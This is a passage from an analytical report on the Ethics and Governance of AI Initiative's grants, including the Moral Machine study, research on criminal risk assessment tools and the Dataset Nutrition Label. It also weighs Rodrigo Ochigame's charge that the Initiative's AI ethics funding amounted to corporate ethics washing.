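The Berkman Klein Center received about $8.3 million in annual grants for 2017 to 2019, and the Media Lab received about $6.2 million for 2017 and 2018. Etulain and colleagues don't explain why the Lab's grants stopped a year earlier, though its last funded year was over before Ito resigned in September 2019. Five other parts of Harvard shared another $1.3 million in network grants, so Harvard and MIT, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, received about two thirds of all the money.

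Hwang and the anchors found the recipients of network grants through people they knew. The largest of these grants, $750,000, helped to start The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. Two of its founders, Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson, had worked on ProPublica's COMPAS story, which had helped to prompt the Initiative. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts got $500,000 to campaign against government use of face recognition.

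The evaluation also lists $400,000 for Hwang, described as the Initiative's previous director, and $400,000 for the University of Texas at Austin. Both grants were for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on investigating disinformation. Etulain and colleagues do not discuss how anyone handled the obvious conflict of interest. Their sums may be unreliable, because the network grants they list add up to about $340,000 more than the total they give.

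In September 2018, the Initiative opened a competition on AI and the news to "anyone, anywhere" (Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, *AI and the News Open Challenge Launches!*, 2018). It received more than 500 applications, half of them from outside the United States. Reviewers chose 66 finalists, and in March 2019 the Initiative named seven winners, who shared $750,000, the same amount as the single grant to The Markup. Three winners that were fighting misinformation received $275,000 between them, a little over a third of the prize money, though Poynter (2019) described it as nearly half.

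### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars, is probably the best-known project on the Initiative's list. Researchers at the Media Lab put it online in June 2016, before the Fund existed. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the results in *Nature*, and the evaluation includes the paper among the works the Initiative supported.

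A visitor to the site sees a driverless car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each session has 13 of these dilemmas. The site varies nine factors, including the number of characters in each group, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. More than 2.3 million people made 39.61 million decisions.

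With so many combinations, Awad and colleagues could estimate the weight of each factor separately. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, averaged over everything else in the scene. People also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. They cared much less about whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians.

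The researchers compared answers from 130 countries and found three broad clusters. In a mostly Asian and Islamic cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for the young was much weaker. In another, made up of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties, people favoured women and physically fit characters more than elsewhere. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less forgiving of jaywalkers, and people in more unequal countries put more weight on a character's social status.

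Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat these results as definitive. Their visitors chose to take part, and were probably more like internet users interested in driverless cars than like whole populations. The scenes are also unrealistic, since a real car could not be certain who was in front of it or who would die. The format also forces a choice, so someone who thinks a car should ignore age can express that opinion only by following some other rule from scene to scene.

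A German government commission took that view in 2017, when it proposed that cars should make no distinction by age or any other personal feature. But according to Etulain and colleagues, the Media Lab reported that a member had called the Moral Machine important to the drafting of the commission's guidelines. If so, the commission probably looked at what the public preferred and decided against it, which seems a sensible way to use a survey. The data are now mainly a record of opinion from before driverless cars were on the roads, and the researchers expected attitudes to change once such cars had killed people.

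### Risk assessment tools

Ito's main research contribution to the Initiative was *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the kind of software that ProPublica had investigated. It acknowledges support from the Fund. Four of its five authors, including Ito, worked at the Media Lab, and the fifth was Zittrain. *Interventions over Predictions* presents no new data, but argues that the debate about such software was wrong to concentrate on accuracy and bias.

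That debate had reached a stalemate. Critics wanted a tool's error rates to be the same for black and white defendants. Defenders replied that fairness required a given score to mean the same risk whatever the defendant's race, and that it did. Both demands are reasonable, but if rearrest rates differ between two groups, no tool can meet both unless it predicts perfectly.

Barabas and colleagues ask instead what the prediction is for. A court that wants to reduce crime needs to know what causes people to reoffend, and most risk assessment tools cannot identify those causes. They rely on regression, a statistical method that finds which facts about a person correlate with rearrest. Machine learning does the same with more facts and more complicated combinations.

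They borrow an example from two other scholars to show the danger. Suppose heavy policing of a neighbourhood leads to more arrests and also makes residents resent the police. Resentment will then predict rearrest very well. But a court that sends people to therapy for their hostile attitudes won't prevent rearrests, because the policing is causing both the attitudes and the arrests.

Their remedy is causal inference, which means testing what happens when you change something. Ideally, researchers would assign people at random to different kinds of treatment or supervision and compare the results. In one such trial in Philadelphia, light supervision of low-risk offenders in the community worked better than intensive supervision by law enforcement. Machine learning would still help suggest what to test. But according to one survey, only 16% of interventions in American criminal justice had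 been tested in a randomised experiment.

One objection is that a judge has to decide today whether to release someone and cannot wait for experimental results. Barabas and colleagues answer that this decision is itself an intervention. High bail keeps people in jail and appears to make them more likely to reoffend later, so the judge should ask under what conditions to release a defendant. That is a good point about bail, but a judge choosing conditions still needs some idea of what the defendant will do. Barabas and colleagues also answer the ethical objection to experimenting on people in the justice system by pointing to the rules that govern medical trials.

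When Massachusetts legislators considered requiring courts across the state to use risk assessment tools, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative worked with the ACLU to urge caution. It gave the Human Rights Data Analysis Group $300,000 to evaluate such tools, partly with causal methods. It gave another $400,000 for research on fairness and explanation led by Moritz Hardt at Berkeley and Zachary Lipton at Carnegie Mellon. One product of that research was WhyNot, free software for testing decisions in simulated worlds. In a $135,000 project at Harvard, researchers studied whether judges decide differently when they can see the main factors behind a score. They were still analysing the results when the evaluation came out.

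### Assembly and a label for data

Assembly was a joint programme of the two anchor institutions for people who build technology. Developers and other professionals took an intensive three-week course at Harvard, then spent 12 weeks in teams working on a problem. The programme began with cybersecurity and turned to AI in 2018.

Sarah Holland, Ahmed Hosny and colleagues noticed that developers often train AI models on datasets they know little about. In *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), they proposed a label, modelled on those on food, that would give developers a standard summary of a dataset's contents before they trained a model on it. The label would consist of modules combining written descriptions with statistics. The team acknowledged that one format might not suit every kind of data. They also saw a risk in checking a dataset against "ground truth" figures, presumably because those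 figures can also be flawed.

The team became an organisation, the Data Nutrition Project, and the Initiative gave it a further $230,000. The project released a second version of the label in 2020. Working with the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, it found that none of the major dermatology datasets it assessed was representative of different skin colours. Software trained on such datasets may miss disease in patients whose skin colours are poorly represented. In 2022 the project was still running with part-time staff, and Assembly had become part of Harvard's new Institute for Rebooting Social Media.

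### Fact-checking WhatsApp in India

Tattle Civic Technologies, one of the seven winners of the news competition, received $100,000. Its founders, Tarunima Prabhakar and Denny George, wanted to help Indian fact-checkers deal with rumours on WhatsApp. WhatsApp chats are private and encrypted, so journalists cannot search them for false stories as they would search a public website.

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative said in *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* that Tattle would try machine learning for recognising languages and matching images. The same picture often comes back with a new caption, and a fact-checker who recognises it can reuse the earlier work. According to Etulain and colleagues, Tattle built a tool that gathers chats users have exported from WhatsApp into a single database, another that collects articles from Indian fact-checking sites,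 and a searchable archive of images and other material relevant to misinformation.

The grant allowed Prabhakar and George to leave their jobs and turn a volunteer project into an organisation. They also faced an ethical problem, because an archive of misinformation from private chats can expose the people who sent it. In 2019 they wrote a paper on how to collect and open up such material responsibly.

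## What did the Initiative achieve, and did it serve the technology industry?

The Initiative paid for a lot of research, helped several organisations get started, and supported campaigns that ended in new laws. Nobody knows how much of this would have happened anyway, because nobody planned to measure it. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the Media Lab, has accused the Lab and the Fund of helping technology companies avoid regulation. The charge has some force against the Lab, which lent its name to an industry-led body that the Lab's director thought was weakening its advice. It fits the Initiative's grants less well, since several paid for campaigns to restrict AI.

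### How the evaluators worked

The Miami Foundation, which had administered the Fund, commissioned Caribou Digital's evaluation in August 2021. Etulain and colleagues read more than 200 documents that the foundation gave them, including grantees' proposals and reports, and interviewed 30 people. Of these, 25 were grantees, three came from the anchor institutions and only two from outside organisations. The evaluators also sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, and eight replied.

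Almost all the evidence therefore came from the Initiative's grantees. It has some value, because a grantee usually knows which officials asked for a briefing and which company adopted its software. But grantees have an interest in describing their work favorably, and even an honest one can't say what would have happened without the grant.

The evaluators would have needed a comparison to find out what the Initiative achieved. The competition on AI and the news offered one, since someone could have followed the 59 losing finalists as well as the seven winners. The judges presumably chose the stronger projects, so this comparison would have made the Initiative look somewhat more effective than it was, but it would have been better than none. The Initiative had no plan for measuring its effects when it began, and Etulain and colleagues had to reconstruct afterwards how its founders had expected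 their grants to bring about change. They advise future funders to settle this at the start.

### What the grantees reported

The evaluators counted more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and almost as many had five or fewer. A University of Regina group that studied misinformation said its dozen or so papers had received more than 2,000 citations. A grant also helped turn a small workshop on fairness in machine learning into a separate annual conference, now called FAccT, which became one of the field's main meeting places.

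Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, and ten linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Seven grantees, which had received a combined total of about $1.4 million, reported only papers, prototypes and other outputs.

The individual cases are more useful than these totals because they vary so much in strength. Amazon provides the best evidence of influence on a company. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had written about the gap between European discrimination law and automated tests of fairness. Amazon used their work for a bias test in SageMaker Clarify, a product for customers who build AI systems, and publicly credited them. The weakest evidence concerns Facebook. The Media Lab took a Facebook post about why users see particular items as a sign that the company had noticed Gobo, a Lab project on how platforms rank content,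 but Facebook had plenty of other reasons to publish the post.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said its fellows had contributed to decisions by Twitter and Pinterest to ban political advertising, but admitted that it was difficult to attribute the decisions directly to their work. J. Nathan Matias, who had left the Lab over Epstein, ran CivilServant, a project on online harassment. The project reported that the comment platform Disqus had added features because of its research.

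The ACLU of Massachusetts used its grant from the Initiative to hire a policy counsel, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, for its campaign against government use of face recognition. Etulain and colleagues credit the campaign with contributing to eight local bans, though the ACLU counted seven. But San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley also banned the technology in 2019, so some Massachusetts towns might have done the same without Falcon-Morano.

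The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, took part in a long campaign for a New York law that makes the police publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. It also supported defendants who wanted to examine DNA-analysis software that implicated them in crimes. In one case the court ordered the software's maker to show its code to the defence.

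The anchors claimed a success of their own in Massachusetts, where the legislature changed its bill in line with their advice after they urged it to study risk assessment tools more thoroughly. The evaluators' sources for this are the anchors' reports and an interview with Ito.

Some influence probably went unreported. Several grantees said that confidentiality agreements, or fear of losing access, kept them from describing their work with companies. The Regina group advised TikTok on an experiment and never learned the result. The count of ten grantees could therefore be too low, even if some of the ten exaggerated their role.

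Etulain and colleagues also criticise the choice of grantees. Universities received 80% of the money, and only six of the 39 grantees were based outside the United States, with two each in South America, Britain and Asia. The anchors had promised to bring the field under a "common roof", but they did not sustain their own collaboration, and nobody organised regular contact among the grantees. One survey respondent called the field of AI ethics "a morass".

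### Ochigame's argument

Ochigame worked as a graduate student in Ito's AI ethics group for 14 months and left on 15 August 2019, the day Ito apologised for his dealings with Epstein. That December, The Intercept published Ochigame's account of the group, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). It accuses companies and universities of using ethical language or research to look responsible while avoiding binding rules, which critics usually call ethics washing. Pierre Omidyar, whose organisation was one of the Fund's two largest donors, also funds The Intercept, as the article discloses.

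A government can let companies follow voluntary principles for a controversial technology, ask for technical adjustments that cost them little, such as testing face recognition software for bias, or severely restrict or ban the technology. Ochigame argues that companies accept voluntary principles and mild rules but fight restrictions that threaten their profits. Large companies may prefer mild rules to none, since they can afford the staff to comply with them more easily than small ones can. While several cities were banning face recognition, Microsoft was lobbying for a Washington state law that would require bias tests instead.

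Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" steers the debate towards outcomes companies can accept. In 2018, Microsoft published ethical principles for AI, and Facebook and IBM announced tools for detecting bias, as protests grew over their contracts with the police, the armed forces and immigration authorities. If people think bias is the only problem with face recognition, they will ask for better software and stop asking whether the police should have it at all.

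Ochigame connects the Fund to this effort, writing that companies often cited research the Fund had supported. The Fund's director, Tim Hwang, had led Google's public policy work on AI. The Fund also sponsored the fairness conference alongside Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Ochigame concludes that the promotion of ethical AI was "a strategic lobbying effort" and that universities gave it legitimacy.

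### The dispute over California's bail law

Ochigame's main example is a statement by the Partnership on AI, the industry-founded body that the Media Lab had joined. The statement concerned S.B. 10, a 2018 California law that would have abolished cash bail and required courts to use risk assessment tools to sort people they might jail before trial. Human Rights Watch (2018) opposed the law, as did several groups that had co-sponsored the bill. The state's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, was to decide how judges should use the tools' scores.

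In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the council. Ochigame and three colleagues at the Lab objected. Their research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools, and one wrote to Ito that the draft made risk assessment look like a technical problem that better data could solve. In December they urged him to leave the Partnership. One suggested that the Lab give the money it spent on the Partnership to organisations doing more substantial work on criminal justice.

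Ito shared their complaint but did not leave. He told David Siegel, a hedge fund manager on MIT's governing board, that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that seemed to work badly. The next month he and members of his group met Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair. Before the meeting Ito wrote that Suleyman had wanted the Partnership to be more than "white washing", but that it was "taking the trajectory that these things take". Ochigame reports that both men discussed the promotion of AI ethics as a whitewashing effort. This is the only account of the meeting, because neither man responded to requests for comment.

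Ito's position is hard to defend. He believed the Partnership was diluting the Lab's advice on whether courts should jail people, but he let it keep using the Lab's name. He also described Siegel as a "potential funder". Ochigame often saw Ito raise moral concerns with executives in a friendly way while asking them for money.

Ochigame judges the statement more harshly than the evidence warrants. The final version noted that many experts thought it could never be just to detain someone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this "meek". Other groups were blunter. *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), submitted by Upturn, a research group on technology and civil rights, and six allies, argued that courts should not use scores to justify detention at all. One of the allies was the AI Now Institute, a grantee of the Initiative.

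Their reasoning was partly legal. A judge may detain a defendant only if no conditions of release would be enough to protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. But a score estimates the risk when the defendant gets no help, not even a text message about the court date. Even a perfectly accurate score would therefore not show whether any conditions would be enough.

EFF sent the council its own comments, and much of what it asked for was technical. It wanted separate scores for missing court and for committing a dangerous offence, a measure of confidence in each score, a record of how the tool had calculated it, and no secret software. The Partnership later made very similar demands. A list of technical requirements is poor evidence of corporate influence, since a civil liberties group that sells no such tools wrote one too. The important difference is that EFF wanted judges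 to base any decision to detain entirely on other factors, while the Partnership objected only to detention based on the score alone.

Axios (2017) reported that EFF and Upturn had both joined the Partnership by then. Membership evidently did not stop them from speaking out. One of Ochigame's colleagues worried instead that non-profit members had no power in the Partnership and merely made it look legitimate.

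### The Partnership's report and what followed

The Partnership on AI set out its fullest position in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. The report came out in April 2019, eight months before Ochigame's article, but it answers part of the charge. It lists ten requirements for such tools, and the Partnership's staff did not believe that any existing tool would meet them all. They told legislators that one option was to stop using the tools in detention decisions until the problems were fixed. They also advised comparing the tools with other possible reforms, not just with cash bail. Ochigame lists the subjects the requirements cover but leaves out the staff's view of existing tools, the option of stopping their use and the advice to consider other reforms.

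Still, the report suggested that courts might reasonably use the tools to release more people automatically, and its contributors could not agree on whether a better tool might one day justify detention without a hearing. Within days, Arnold Ventures, a leading promoter of pretrial risk assessment, agreed with the Partnership's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). Its support suggests that courts could accept the principles and carry on much as before. Many of the Partnership's members feared that officials would set standards "with the aim of being easy to meet".

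S.B. 10 never took effect because California's voters rejected it in November 2020, in a referendum that the bail bond industry paid for. But courts in the state kept using risk assessment tools under other legislation. According to the Judicial Council of California (2025), the tools must be validated at least every three years, and a required report covers their accuracy by race, ethnicity and gender. In September 2025 the council opposed a bill on automated decisions, arguing in its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025) that the bill would take the tools away from judges.

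California thus has roughly the kind of mild regulation that Ochigame says companies prefer, but the courts were defending it. Technology companies had little at stake because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools, and the market was small. Ochigame thinks this is why the Partnership could make a concession. It also makes S.B. 10 a weak test of whether companies use ethics to protect their profits. Face recognition would be a better test, because the same companies had a large market to lose.

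### How much of the argument holds

The evidence supports Ochigame on what companies will accept. Access Now, a digital rights group that the Initiative had funded, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year. It had joined hoping to change how companies behaved, but wrote that it had not seen the Partnership change their attitude. It wanted a ban on face recognition and other biometric mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's work could never match that position. Access Now did not get the influence it wanted even though, according to VentureBeat, more than half of the Partnership's 100 or so members were by then non-profit, civic or human rights groups.

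Ochigame's claim that most well-funded research on ethical AI suits the technology lobby is too broad, and no count supports it. The lobby also did not invent the field. In an essay excerpted by Public Seminar (2024), Peter Asaro, a scholar of technology and a campaigner against autonomous weapons, traces it to older work on machine ethics and software safety. He also describes a separate body of research on how automated systems harm poor people and minorities. Asaro agrees with Ochigame about the companies, calling their principles non-binding, unenforced and intended to prevent regulation.

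Research on bias can also support a ban. The grassroots coalition that Ochigame sided with on S.B. 10 opposed risk assessment tools outright because racial disparities in policing had tainted the data.

Ochigame's argument is weakest on the Fund. There was good reason for suspicion, since two technology investors, Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, supplied about three quarters of the money, Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, and the director, Hwang, was a former Google policy specialist. But Ochigame gives no example of a donor or Hwang stopping a project or changing its findings. The grantees included the ACLU of Massachusetts, EFF, Access Now and AI Now, all of which sought legal limits on AI. Ochigame's own group opposed risk assessment tools altogether, and it worked for one of the people who ran the Fund.

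On military AI, Ochigame points out that a Pentagon advisory board cited academics sponsored by the Fund in ethical principles that allowed some systems to be biased against enemy fighters. But a Harvard programme with a grant from the Fund told the evaluators that its research had influenced the International Committee of the Red Cross's call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

But these grants were a small part of the total. Etulain and colleagues put the share that went to advocacy organisations at 5%. The anchors, which received most of the money, had much closer relations with industry. In 2018 they attended a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to offer advice on content moderation before he testified to Congress. The best-documented effect on a company, Amazon's bias test, is the sort of adjustment that Ochigame says companies welcome. The test may well have helped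 people whom a biased system would have treated unfairly, but it did not stop Amazon or its customers from doing anything they wanted.

Ochigame's own emails from 2018 suggest that the Fund did not cause the Lab to stay in the Partnership. In them, Ochigame told Ito that with tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individuals, the Lab could afford "a bold position". If Ochigame was right, it was Ito who kept the Lab in the Partnership, and he was responsible both for the Lab's position on AI and for staying on good terms with potential funders.

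### Later writing on ethics washing

The accusation was already familiar when Ochigame made it. In April 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger said companies were funding research to delay regulation and called on universities to take the debate away from them, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). Since then critics have paid more attention to why academics cooperate.

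In *Economies of Virtue* (2022), Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted Ochigame's article and put much of the blame on university finances. As governments cut funding, researchers look for subjects that attract outside money, and AI ethics is one of them. The field can end up dependent on the companies it is supposed to hold to account. Phan and colleagues admit to feeling the same pressure. They had noticed how easy AI ethics was to fund, and they paid for their own project with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars. Their explanation is more convincing than one based on a lobbying plan, because it does not require anyone to have intended the result. It also suggests that philanthropic money like the Fund's could make researchers more independent, provided the donors have no stake in the findings.

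Phan and colleagues also discuss "ethics bashing", the legal scholar Elettra Bietti's term for the backlash against ethics in technology. Contributors to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*, asked whether ethics was the right way to approach the problem. DIGIt0's *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics* describes the work of the philosopher Jaana Parviainen. She thinks part of the problem is that companies and academics now use the same terms, which makes it hard to tell research from corporate rhetoric, regardless of who funded the research.

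Harcourt (2026), interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that attacking AI can be a way of avoiding the public's own responsibility for the values AI embodies. He has a point about chatbots, which learn from what people write. His argument is less effective against Ochigame, whose complaint is about who gets to influence the law.
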